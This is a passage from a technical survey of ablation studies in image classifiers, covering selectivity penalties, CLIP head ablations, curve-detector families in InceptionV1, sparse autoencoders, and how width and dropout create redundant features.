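Rewarding selectivity made the networks worse. With a strong enough reward, the accuracy of ResNet18 fell from about 52% to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading each class signal over several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them still is. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective weighted sums. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty grew, although hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty evidently removed some selectivity from the network rather than only spreading it across units.

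These results show that a network can learn to classify images with much less selective units, but not that a network with selective units doesn't use them. AlexNet lost half of its possible accuracy on waterfalls when it lost one unit, and it would depend on that unit just as much even if another AlexNet had learned to classify waterfalls without such a unit.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) later proposed a sharper ablation test. If a network needs units selective for curves, deleting one should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and deleting a more selective unit should lower it more. They would compare these drops with the effect of deleting a direction that represents curves across many units. Like Zhou and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos would look for damage where they expect it, but a duplicate curve detector could still hide that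 damage.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and found that selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell quickly in the early and intermediate layers, but not to zero. Penalising selectivity in those layers from the start of training made the network significantly worse, but penalising it from epoch 5 onwards made little difference. They suggest that the selective units in these layers of a trained network are left over from early training. If so, deleting some units does little harm because the network no longer relies on them as it did early in training.

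In the last group of layers, however, Ranadive and colleagues found that deleting channels progressively, starting with the most selective, did more damage than deleting them at random. Morcos and colleagues had deleted channels one at a time in a similar network and found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers. Selective channels in these layers may compensate for one another's loss, or each may make a small contribution that is noticeable only when many are deleted.

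### Ablating every head of a CLIP image encoder

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ablated each of the 144 attention heads in a vision transformer, one at a time. The transformer was the image network of a Chinese version of CLIP, and was the size of ViT-Base. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. After each ablation, they tested how well the model found the right image for a caption among 1,000 image-caption pairs. They scored it by mean recall, the average of how often the right image came first, in the top five and in the top ten.

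Their ablation was milder than the usual kinds. They multiplied the head's attention to the image patches by 0.1, then rescaled all its weights to add up to 1. If a head gave the class token a weight of 0.2 and the patches 0.8 in total, it now gives them about 0.71 and 0.29. The head still passes on some information about the patches but draws much more on the class token. An improvement might therefore come from the extra weight on the class token rather than the reduced weight on the patches.

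Mean recall was 79.9% in the intact model. Deleting a single head raised it for 63 of the 144 heads, lowered it for 50 and left it the same to one decimal place for 31. The largest loss was 3.7 points and the largest gain 1.2, both from heads in the last layer. For 112 heads, recall changed by no more than 0.3 points. With 1,000 captions and three recall scores, 0.3 points is a net change of nine hits in 3,000, and other captions could easily reverse the sign of such a small difference.

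Some of the gains were real, though. When Lin and colleagues ablated together all 63 heads whose individual ablation had helped, mean recall rose by 2.6 points on the pairs they had used to choose the heads and by 1.5 on a separate test set. The smaller gain on the test set suggests that ablating some of the heads had helped only by chance. The individual gains add up to 17.1 points, far more than the combined gain of 2.6, so they can't be treated as independent.

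Lin and colleagues call the harmful heads redundant. In circuit research, a head is redundant if another part of the network can do its work, and a head that makes retrieval worse may have no such backup. A small gain in performance after an ablation is no better evidence of redundancy than a small loss.

Whether a head is harmful also depends on the images. Lin and colleagues used ordinary captioned photographs to search automatically for heads to suppress in an English CLIP model from the OpenCLIP project. On a different benchmark, with those heads suppressed, the correct image ranked first for 77.4% of captions for natural images, up from 74.8%, but for 20.3% of captions for pictures of computer code, down from 27.7%. Some heads that hurt performance on photographs apparently helped with code, so an effect near zero on a mixed set of images could combine gains on some with losses on others.

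## Duplicated and rotated feature detectors as backups

AlexNet still recognised many bedrooms after losing its bed detector, and a second bed detector could explain why. Image classifiers contain many similar units. Some are duplicates that respond to the same thing, while others detect the same pattern rotated, flipped or resized. Whether a unit can compensate for a deleted one depends on which kind it is.

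Duplicate features often form in wide layers and respond to the same images. An equivariant feature family is a set of detectors for one pattern in different orientations, reflections, scales or colours, and its members respond most strongly to different images. For example, a detector for upward-bulging curves barely responds to a curve that bulges left, while the family's detector for left-bulging curves responds strongly.

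The name comes from mathematics, where a function *f* is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies this to ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. Here *x* is an image, *g* is a rotation, and *f*(*x*) lists the ten detectors' responses at one position. Suppose the detectors are exactly 36 degrees apart and *f*(*x*) = (9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2). If *g* rotates the image by 36 degrees, the responses become (2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which are the same numbers moved along by one place. An exact duplicate of the first detector would have dropped from 9 to 2 along with it, so we can distinguish a duplicate from a rotated version by rotating the image.

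### The families in InceptionV1

In the early layers of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found rotated families of edge, line and curve detectors. Units that detect one colour surrounded by its opposite come in different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Circle detectors come in many sizes, but usually in different layers, with the small ones early and the large ones late. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, become more common. The copies are only approximate. Some families are missing a member, and a unit's connections may differ slightly from the others'.

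The curve family is the most closely studied. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten units in layer mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. They took photographs that excited one unit, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each unit's response was roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped responding, the next started. The family covers all orientations, but unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones between neighbouring detectors. Other units that respond to curves in two different orientations help to fill these gaps.

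The weights have the same symmetry. Curve detectors in mixed3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. An earlier detector excites a later one if the two are tuned to similar orientations and inhibits it if they are tuned to opposite ones, and this pattern of weights rotates from one mixed3b detector to the next.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of this algorithm by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. They compared its curve detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves, and the handmade units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about the same project, Olah (2020) said that the reconstruction involved hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small Python program filled in the weights. The match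 is good evidence that the researchers know how InceptionV1 detects a curve, but it does not show how much the classifier depends on its curve detectors or whether one of them can replace another.

### When a sibling can act as a backup

A duplicated or rotated detector can compensate for a deleted one only if it responds to the same image and later units use its signal in the same way. Whether it responds depends on how much the two detectors' preferred stimuli differ and how broadly each is tuned.

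An idealised family illustrates this. Suppose each detector's response falls off as a Gaussian with a width (standard deviation) of 20 degrees:

$$r(d) = e^{-d^2 / (2 \cdot 20^2)}$$

where *d* is the angle in degrees between the curve in the image and the detector's preferred orientation. The response is 1 for a perfect match, 0.53 at 22.5 degrees and 0.08 at 45 degrees. A downstream unit sums the responses of the whole family. The image contains a curve that perfectly matches one detector, and a researcher zero-ablates that detector.

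| Spacing of detectors | Number in the family | Sum before | Sum after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 8 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 36° | 10 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 22.5° | 16 | 2.23 | 1.23 | 55% |

These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in InceptionV1. Doubling the number of detectors raises the share of the response that survives from 14% to 55%, even though the ablation removes a response of 1 in both cases. The share also depends on the image. If the curve's orientation is exactly halfway between those of two detectors 45 degrees apart, both respond equally, and deleting one leaves 50%.

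In this example, the siblings contribute as much after the ablation as before it. Their contributions simply add, so the interaction is zero and they are not backups in the strict sense. The loss may go unnoticed only because the margin is larger than the loss. That changes if the downstream unit's response levels off, for example if its output is the sum capped at 1. In the family with a spacing of 22.5 degrees, the output is then 1 with all the detectors, with only the best-matched one, or with only its siblings, whose contributions add up to 1.23. Either the best-matched detector or its siblings are enough, as in the network with max(A, B). In the family with a spacing of 45 degrees, deleting the best-matched detector cuts the output from 1 to 0.16.

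Real curve detectors match the Gaussian only roughly. Cammarata and colleagues found that in one detector, unit 379, curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation gave values near zero before the ReLU, and curves further away gave strongly negative values, which the ReLU turns into zero. They also found that tiny changes in a drawn curve could change the response dramatically. Tight curves excited each detector over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones, because a tight curve contains more orientations. Siblings should therefore overlap more on tight curves, and the same ablation might do less harm on those curves.

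Units in later layers may also use rotated copies of a feature detector for different purposes. A circle detector in InceptionV1 combines curve detectors of different orientations, each at its own place around the circle. If all ten curve detectors contributed equally, deleting one would remove a tenth of the circle detector's excitation on a complete circle. The other nine would not compensate, since they would still detect only their own parts of the circle. On an image with just a short arc in the missing orientation, the circle detector could lose most of its response.

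Hamblin and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they pruned the connections behind a detector for concentric circles. The pruned detector still responded across a range of sizes but lost its sensitivity to arcs at some rotations. A test using only complete circles might miss this loss. The pruning removed many connections at once, so it did not test what the siblings could do after the loss of a single curve detector.

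### Curve detectors that are not single neurons

The ten curve detectors are individual neurons, but a network can also represent a feature as a direction across several neurons. A researcher who inspects neurons one at a time can miss such a feature and so underestimate how densely a family of detectors covers its range.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for directions of this kind with a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them at a time:

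$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *x* is the vector of activations at one position in the image, *b* is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. A penalty during training keeps most of the $f_i$ at or near zero. The layer mixed3b has parallel branches, and Gorton trained the autoencoder on the one where the known curve detectors are concentrated. The autoencoder has eight times as many features as that branch has neurons.

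Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves in orientations where the family of neurons had a gap. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton retrained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty, the feature for both orientations weakened and the two single-orientation features strengthened, which suggests that the neuron carries two separate curve signals.

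In the idealised family, extra detectors between the known ones increase the overlap, so more of the signal survives an ablation. Someone who knew of only eight detectors, spaced 45 degrees apart, would expect deleting the best-matched one to remove 86% of the summed response. If there were eight more undiscovered detectors between them, the loss would be only 45%. The 41-point difference could look like compensation by later layers, even though all the undiscovered detectors were already active before the ablation.

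How well the hidden features can serve as backups depends on which neurons carry them. If a feature is a mixture of two neighbouring curve neurons, deleting either neuron also damages the feature, so it is not an independent backup. A feature carried mainly by other neurons would survive. Gorton later trained autoencoders on all branches of mixed3b together and found that even the feature most concentrated in the branch with the known curve detectors had about 20% of its positive weight in other branches. Deleting all ten curve neurons could therefore leave some curve information behind. Gorton did not run ablations, so it is still unknown how well InceptionV1 could classify images with what remains.

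The number of curve features may depend on how the network is decomposed. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that a concept often occupies a small, continuous region of activation space, which sparse autoencoders split into separate directions. They trained autoencoders whose basic element is a block of several directions, and report that the curve neurons of InceptionV1 all read from one continuous "curve manifold". Position along it presumably represents orientation. If they are right, ten neurons or thirty dictionary features are different samples of the same manifold, and a researcher who deletes them one at a time will keep finding neighbours that carry nearly the same signal. Removing the whole block would delete them all at once, but would also damage anything else that uses those directions.

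### Finding a whole family with group crosscoders

To delete a family of feature detectors, a researcher first has to find all its members. Olah and colleagues did this by going through neurons by hand, which they admit can be a lot of work. Gorton (2024) automated the search in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*.

A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that also learns how each feature changes as the image turns or flips. Gorton made 32 versions of each ImageNet photograph by rotating it to 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and mirroring each result. The crosscoder receives mixed3b's activations on the original photograph only and predicts the activations at the corresponding point in all 32 versions. Each feature's dictionary vector therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version.

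If two features are siblings, their vectors contain similar blocks in a different order. Gorton measures this with

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g} \cos\big(f_i,\, g(f_j)\big)$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two dictionary vectors, *g* rearranges the blocks in the way that a particular rotation or reflection would, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. For a simplified example, take four rotations and let each block be a single number. A feature with blocks (9, 1, 0, 1) and its sibling with blocks (1, 9, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of only 0.22. Shift the second list by one place and the similarity is 1.

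Gorton grouped the features of mixed3b by this measure and found distinct clusters that largely matched the families Olah and colleagues had proposed. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer gave less distinct clusters. The crosscoder also revealed each feature's symmetry. A curve detector's blocks repeat only after 360 degrees, while a line detector's repeat after 180 degrees because a line looks the same upside down.

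Such a cluster is a useful list of candidates for ablation, but a feature in it is not necessarily a backup for the others. The curve family includes detectors for opposite orientations, which rarely respond to the same curve. A feature that could replace a curve detector also might not be a rotated or mirrored copy of it, and the crosscoder would then put it in a different cluster. Gorton's version does not account for differences in size and colour, though the method could be extended to them.

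Another way to avoid searching for siblings is to build them into the network. Olah and colleagues trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It developed families of curve, boundary and fur detectors. They made no effort to tune the network and its accuracy was very poor, so ablating its siblings would be of little use for predicting how a good classifier would perform without them.

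### Mirrored pathways that merge

Mirrored dog-head detectors are a harder case because they respond to different images, but later units use their outputs interchangeably. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace separate pathways through InceptionV1 for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The pathways run in parallel for three layers and inhibit each other at each step. They then feed units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

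On a photograph of a dog facing left, the right-facing pathway is mostly inactive, so it is a poor backup for the left-facing pathway even though either can excite the final unit. Deleting the left-facing pathway should reduce accuracy only on photographs of left-facing dogs, which would be hard to see in the average. Roughly 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds. If half of the dogs face left, they make up about 5% of the test images, and a 20-point drop in accuracy on those images would lower overall accuracy by only 1 point. A researcher could detect the damage by sorting the photographs by the direction the dog faces, or by testing each photograph together with its mirror image.

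The mutual inhibition complicates this, because deleting one pathway also stops it from inhibiting the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a left-facing head gives the left pathway an input of 8 and the right pathway an input of 3, because eyes and fur excite both. The left pathway subtracts half of its own activity from the right one, which outputs relu(3 − 4) = 0. The final unit adds the two pathways and outputs 8. Without the left pathway, the right one outputs 3, and so does the final unit. The right pathway is a weak backup that stays dormant until the left one is deleted, then restores 3 of the 8. InceptionV1 also has more direct connections from detectors for parts of the head to the later head detectors, which bypass both pathways and could preserve more of the response.

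One ablation suggests that neither route is enough. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks causes InceptionV1 to misclassify animals that face right. The report is a single line on a slide, so it is unclear how large the effect was or whether left-facing animals were also affected. Still, it is direct evidence that the mirrored detector did not fully replace the deleted one, which could not have been established from their similar tuning alone.

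Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, used ablation to study detectors for the same pattern at different sizes. Each block of ResNet18 adds its output to its input, channel by channel. In some channels, the input responds to a small version of a pattern and the block's output to a larger one, so their sum responds to both. Longon identified these channels using synthetic images optimised to excite them. Enlarging the input's preferred image had to increase the response of the block's output, and the sum had to respond about equally strongly to the preferred images of the input and the block's output. About 18% of the channels in each of two intermediate blocks met both conditions, 23 in one and 46 in the other.

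Longon then mean-ablated all the passing channels in a block and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs enlarged by cropping 10% to 50% of their width and height. For comparison, Longon ablated the same number of randomly chosen non-passing channels in each of ten trials. The passing channels might matter more for every photograph, enlarged or not, so Longon looked for random sets whose ablation lowered accuracy at least as much at normal size. Such sets were rare in the later block, where Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than ablating the passing channels did.

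In both blocks, ablating the passing channels was relatively more harmful on enlarged photographs than on ordinary ones. The difference was small but consistent across all five enlargements, and Longon calls the findings tentative. They support the idea that channels combining two sizes of a pattern help the network recognise objects at different sizes.

The experiment ablates each channel after the two signals have merged, which removes both, so it does not test whether one size can back up the other. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the small-pattern signal and the large-pattern signal from the sum separately, and compare the damage on photographs of different sizes. If the two signals serve different images, removing one should do most of its harm at the size that signal detects. If they overlap enough for either to excite the channel, removing one should do little harm,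 and only removing both should cause a large loss.

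## How width, dropout and stochastic depth produce redundant features

Networks can learn ten curve detectors or spread one signal over several units without being explicitly trained to, so something in the way researchers build and train them must favour redundancy. Three candidates are width, dropout and stochastic depth. A wide layer may have more units than its task needs. Dropout disables random units at each training step, and stochastic depth does the same to whole blocks of layers. The cause matters for ablation because it suggests whether a backup might be in the same layer or a later one, and whether to expect a few copies or hundreds of weak ones.

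### What a wide layer does with its spare neurons

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers, from which the network computes its logits. They kept a random subset of the layer's neurons, zero-ablated the rest, and measured how well the network still classified images. They call the kept neurons a chunk, and drew 500 random chunks of each size.

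The main networks were a fully connected one that separated odd from even MNIST digits, with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, and convolutional ones for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), with 512 and 1,024. Chunks of only about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100 were enough to keep accuracy on the training images close to 100%. The last hidden layer therefore had room for about ten separate chunks of this kind in the digit network and about five in each of the other two.

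On test images, chunks above this critical size followed a simple law:

$$\text{error}(w) - \text{error}_\infty \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}$$

Here *w* is the number of neurons in the chunk and $\text{error}_\infty$ is the error of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks. Quadrupling *w* halves the excess error. Averaging independent measurements reduces error at the same rate, so extra neurons seem to repeat a measurement already present in the chunk. Below the critical size, the error fell faster because each added neuron still contributed new information.

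Doimo and colleagues then tried to predict the activity of every neuron in the layer from a weighted sum of the chunk's neurons. For chunks above the critical size, the prediction was nearly perfect, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. For smaller chunks the errors were correlated, as expected if several neurons shared a feature missing from the chunk. They concluded that a wide layer splits into groups, which they call clones, whose neurons carry the same information and differ only by independent noise.

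Clones appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and fit its training set perfectly. When Doimo and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the error no longer followed the square-root law and the prediction errors stayed correlated. The full CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error at about epoch 160, but chunks of 128 and 256 neurons needed roughly another 20 epochs to do the same, so a network whose training stops early may not have clones.

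ImageNet networks usually fail this condition. Doimo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the usual number, and it still misclassified about 8% of its training images. They found no clones in it, and even 4,096 of the neurons could not reproduce all the variation in the full layer. Most of the circuits in vision research come from ImageNet classifiers, so finding clones of the last layer in a wide CIFAR-10 network is not enough to show that InceptionV1 has clones of its car circuit.

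Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not improve its test error. But with wider earlier layers and the last layer held at 128 neurons, the last layer became so redundant that 16 of its neurons, chosen at random, could fit the training set.

Clones don't act as backups that take over when other neurons are lost. Each logit is a weighted sum over the last layer, so the neurons' contributions to it add without interacting. Keeping a random fifth of the neurons should therefore leave about a fifth of every logit. If the correct class had a logit of 10 and the next-highest class had 6, they would fall to about 2 and 1.2. The margin would shrink from 4 to 0.8, but the prediction would stay the same.

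### Tolerance without any special training

Wide networks can tolerate random deletions even if nothing in training encourages it. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer whose output is an average over *N* neurons:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, \sigma(x, w_i)$$

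In a network whose output is an average over its neurons, removing all but *M* neurons after ordinary training without dropout, and rescaling the rest so that the output is again an average, changes the loss by an amount that scales at most as $\sqrt{\log M / M}$, plus a term that becomes negligible if the training steps are small enough. The first term doesn't depend on the original width, so cutting a network from a million neurons to 1,000 should do about as much harm as cutting it from 10,000 to 1,000.

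In a very wide network, the weights of each neuron behave like an independent draw from one common distribution, so 1,000 draws give nearly the same average as a million. The proof assumes that training uses each example only once, but Doimo and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 200 passes over the same images, which may be why weight decay mattered so much in those networks.

The proof holds only if the experimenter chooses which neurons to delete without looking at the trained weights, but a researcher who ablates a circuit picks units because of what they do. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that a network will survive the loss of a random sample of neurons, but not the ablation of a well-chosen circuit.

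### Units that can go and units that repeat others

Deleting units at random doesn't show whether they are duplicates or do nothing. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two. It calls a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer, the simplest case being an exact duplicate.

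They showed by construction that a unit can have either property without the other. The table gives three networks that compute the same output as a narrow network but are twice as wide. The narrow network's output is the activity of one unit, *u*, times a weight of 1. The numbers are invented and are for an image on which *u* = 4.

| Units in the wide network | Output weights | Output | Without the first unit | Without the second unit |
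|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* and a copy of *u* | 1 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| *u* and an unrelated unit | 1 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| *u* and a copy of *u* | 10.5 and −9.5 | 4 | −38 | 42 |

In the last network, both units carry the same information, and a linear probe could read it from either. Deleting either unit ruins the output because the two large weights only work as a pair. A duplicate feature is therefore not enough to show that a network has a backup. The first two networks behave identically under ablation, even though only one contains a copy. In both, the second unit's output weight is zero, so it could not replace the first.

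Casper and colleagues then trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. They used ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, and some small networks on artificial data. They could widen only one layer of Inception-v3 beyond its standard size. To measure prunability, they deleted random units until the network's label changed for 20% of the test images. In convolutional layers, they deleted single positions of a channel instead of whole channels. To measure redundancy, they counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in a layer's activity, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant.

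Doubling the width of an untrained network should, on average, double the number of units of each type. In the trained networks, the numbers of redundant and prunable units more than doubled in all but two comparisons. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet56s that had memorised random labels. The number of useful units also grew with width, but more slowly.

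Among AlexNets that differed only in the variance of their initial weights, those with more prunable units had fewer redundant ones, although accuracy held up as width increased in all of them. An ablation that has no effect could therefore have different explanations in two networks with the same architecture and training data.

Redundant units also multiplied with width in networks that memorised random labels, so a network can have many redundant units without having learned anything that generalises. This is compatible with Morcos and colleagues' finding that memorising networks withstand fewer deletions, because they compared networks of one size, while Casper and colleagues measured how the number of redundant units grows with width.

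### Any large enough sample will do

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a pretrained layer a new task needs. They trained a linear probe for the new task on a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer and compared it with a probe trained on the whole layer. With a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a probe on 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

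Random subsets of neurons gave almost the same accuracy as other subsets of the same size. If only a few neurons had held the useful information, some subsets would have missed them and performed badly. This is diffuse redundancy, in which a layer spreads information so widely that any large enough random subset of its neurons carries most of it.

To compare networks, Nanda and colleagues define

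$$DR = 1 - \frac{f_{\min}}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of neurons in the layer and $f_{\min}$ is the smallest number of random neurons whose probes reach, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. The table uses a share of 90%. The numbers of neurons needed follow from the published values of *DR* and are rough, because the researchers tried only a few subset sizes.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | *DR*, CIFAR-10 | Neurons needed | *DR*, Flowers | Neurons needed |
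|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 0.70 | 115 | 0.50 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 102 | 0.50 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 205 | 0.20 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 102 | 0.50 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 205 | 0.80 | 819 |

On CIFAR-10 the probe needs between 100 and about 200 neurons from every network, although the layers differ in width by a factor of more than ten. The wide layers look more redundant mostly because the task needs about the same number from each. Nanda and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet50 with smaller last layers, and the results support this explanation. When the layer had only eight neurons, the probe needed more than 90% of it.

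The same ResNet50 layer can lose 90% of its neurons and still distinguish trucks from frogs, but it can lose only 20% and still classify the photographs in Flowers, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. A layer is redundant only relative to a task, so a null result on a coarse task is poor evidence about a finer one. Removing neurons also reduced accuracy much more for a few classes than for the rest.

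Nanda and colleagues found diffuse redundancy in ImageNet classifiers even when the task was ImageNet itself, while Doimo and colleagues found no clones in their ImageNet classifiers. Doimo and colleagues kept the network's own output weights and required the chunk to reproduce nearly all of the layer's activity, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each subset and accepted a small loss of accuracy. A new probe may use neurons that the network does not, so its success does not show how well the network would do after an ablation.

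### A few copies or a thousand weak carriers

Deleting a small circuit should affect a network with a few discrete copies of a feature differently from one with diffuse redundancy. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units carries a wheel signal of 4. In the first network, four duplicate wheel detectors carry the signal, and the next layer takes the largest of their outputs. In the second, all 1,000 units carry it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 10, and the next layer averages the units that remain after the deletion.

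| Units deleted | Four copies | A thousand weak carriers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 ± 0.32 |
| One wheel detector, or any one carrier | 4 | 4 ± 0.32 |
| All four wheel detectors, or any four carriers | 0 | 4 ± 0.32 |
| 900 units at random | 0 in 66% of draws, otherwise 4 | 4 ± 1.00 |

If a layer contains four copies of a detector, deleting all four removes the signal, and a researcher who finds the other three can prove that they were backups. No small set of units has this effect when the redundancy is diffuse. Deleting any four units does about as much as deleting any other four, and the signal becomes unreliable only after the researcher has deleted most of the layer.

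Diffuse redundancy can explain a null result, but it also undermines the claim that the circuit is where the network detects wheels. If deleting a proposed wheel circuit does no more harm than deleting the same number of random units because the whole layer carries the wheel signal, then the circuit is just a sample of the layer. Anyone who offers this explanation should show that the damage grows steadily as they delete more random units, because otherwise the circuit may simply be irrelevant.

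Real classifiers do not spread every feature evenly across their units. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single unit from AlexNet lowered its accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points, which could not happen if all 256 channels in that unit's layer carried the waterfall signal equally.

Testing random chunks of neurons can't show whether the clones described by Doimo and colleagues are discrete copies. If 500 neurons were five copies each of 100 different features, a random chunk of 100 neurons would miss every copy of about a third of the features, and accuracy should fall. On the CIFAR-10 training images, it hardly fell. Either the layer has far fewer distinct features with many copies of each, or most neurons mix several features. The first is possible, since Doimo and colleagues estimate that the layer's activity varies along only about 12 dimensions. In either case, deleting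 a handful of neurons would have no visible effect.

### Why dropout favours spreading a signal

Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability *p* at every training step. The usual version also divides the surviving outputs by 1 − *p* to keep the average output the same. After training, all units stay on.

Suppose that a feature has to contribute a total of *T* to some later sum, and that *k* units share this equally, so each supplies *T*/*k*. Dropout multiplies each share by a random number *m*, which is 0 with probability *p* and 1/(1 − *p*) otherwise. The mean of *m* is 1, and its variance is

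$$\text{Var}(m) = (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} - 1 = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Dropout treats the *k* units independently, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\text{total}) = k \cdot \left(\frac{T}{k}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{T^2}{k}$$

The average total is always *T*, but the noise shrinks as the number of units grows. With *p* = 0.5 and *T* = 4:

| Units sharing the signal | Each supplies | Possible totals in one training step | Variance | Chance of losing the whole signal |
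|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 or 8 | 16 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 4 | 1 in 16 |

Noise in the total makes the output wrong more often during training, so training has a reason to prefer four units to one. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, made this precise. For a network trained on squared error, with a single output and dropout on its last hidden layer, they proved that the average loss with dropout equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty. If $c_j(x)$ is the contribution of unit *j* to the output on example *x* (its activity times its output weight), the penalty is

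$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)} \cdot \text{mean}_x \sum_j c_j(x)^2$$

In the example above, the sum of squares is *T*²/*k*. The penalty is half the variance, which makes it 8 for one unit and 2 for four.

The test of the formula used networks with 1,000 hidden units and the first 1,000 images of MNIST. Some networks were trained with dropout, and others with the penalty added to their loss instead. Both kinds reached similar test accuracy, above 88%, while a network with neither reached 79%. The penalty therefore seems to account for most of dropout's effect on these small networks.

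It also gives a reason to expect duplicate features. For a fixed total on any one image, the sum of squares is smallest when every unit contributes equally. If that is true on every image, the units' activities rise and fall together, which makes them duplicates. Zhang and Xu report such an effect in two-layer networks, starting from conditions in which weights normally stay close to their random initial values. With dropout, the hidden neurons' input weights clustered around a few shared directions. Two ReLU neurons whose input weights (and biases) point the same way respond to the same inputs and differ only in scale.

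A network can reduce the penalty by making exact copies, but it can also do so by changing only its output weights, so that it relies a little on each of many units that already carry the signal. Every unit in this derivation contributes while the network is intact, so the derivation does not describe dormant backups that become active only when another unit fails.

### What dropout does in image classifiers

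Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained with dropout work with many of their units missing, assuming the classes are well enough separated. Each training step uses a smaller network made up of the units that dropout has left on, and the error of these smaller networks on new data shrinks towards zero, on average, as training goes on. The wide networks of Shevchenko and Mondelli acquired a similar tolerance from ordinary training, so dropout may not be necessary for it.

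To find out what dropout adds, Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50s on ImageNet with dropout in the last hidden layer at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8. They also trained one with DeCov, a penalty on correlated activity between neurons. Neither method had much effect on diffuse redundancy, and the results were almost the same at every strength. The researchers had expected both methods to increase redundancy, because each should push the network to store similar information in different parts of the layer. They suggest that diffuse redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer.

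This is strong evidence that dropout isn't the main cause of diffuse redundancy in such layers, but weaker evidence against the derivation. If a signal is already spread evenly over 2,048 neurons, dropout at *p* = 0.8 adds noise only about 4% as large as the signal ($\sqrt{4/2048}$), so spreading it further helps very little. The measure may also have missed an effect, because the penalty applies to each unit's contribution, which depends on the network's own output weights, and Nanda and colleagues replaced those with a new probe.

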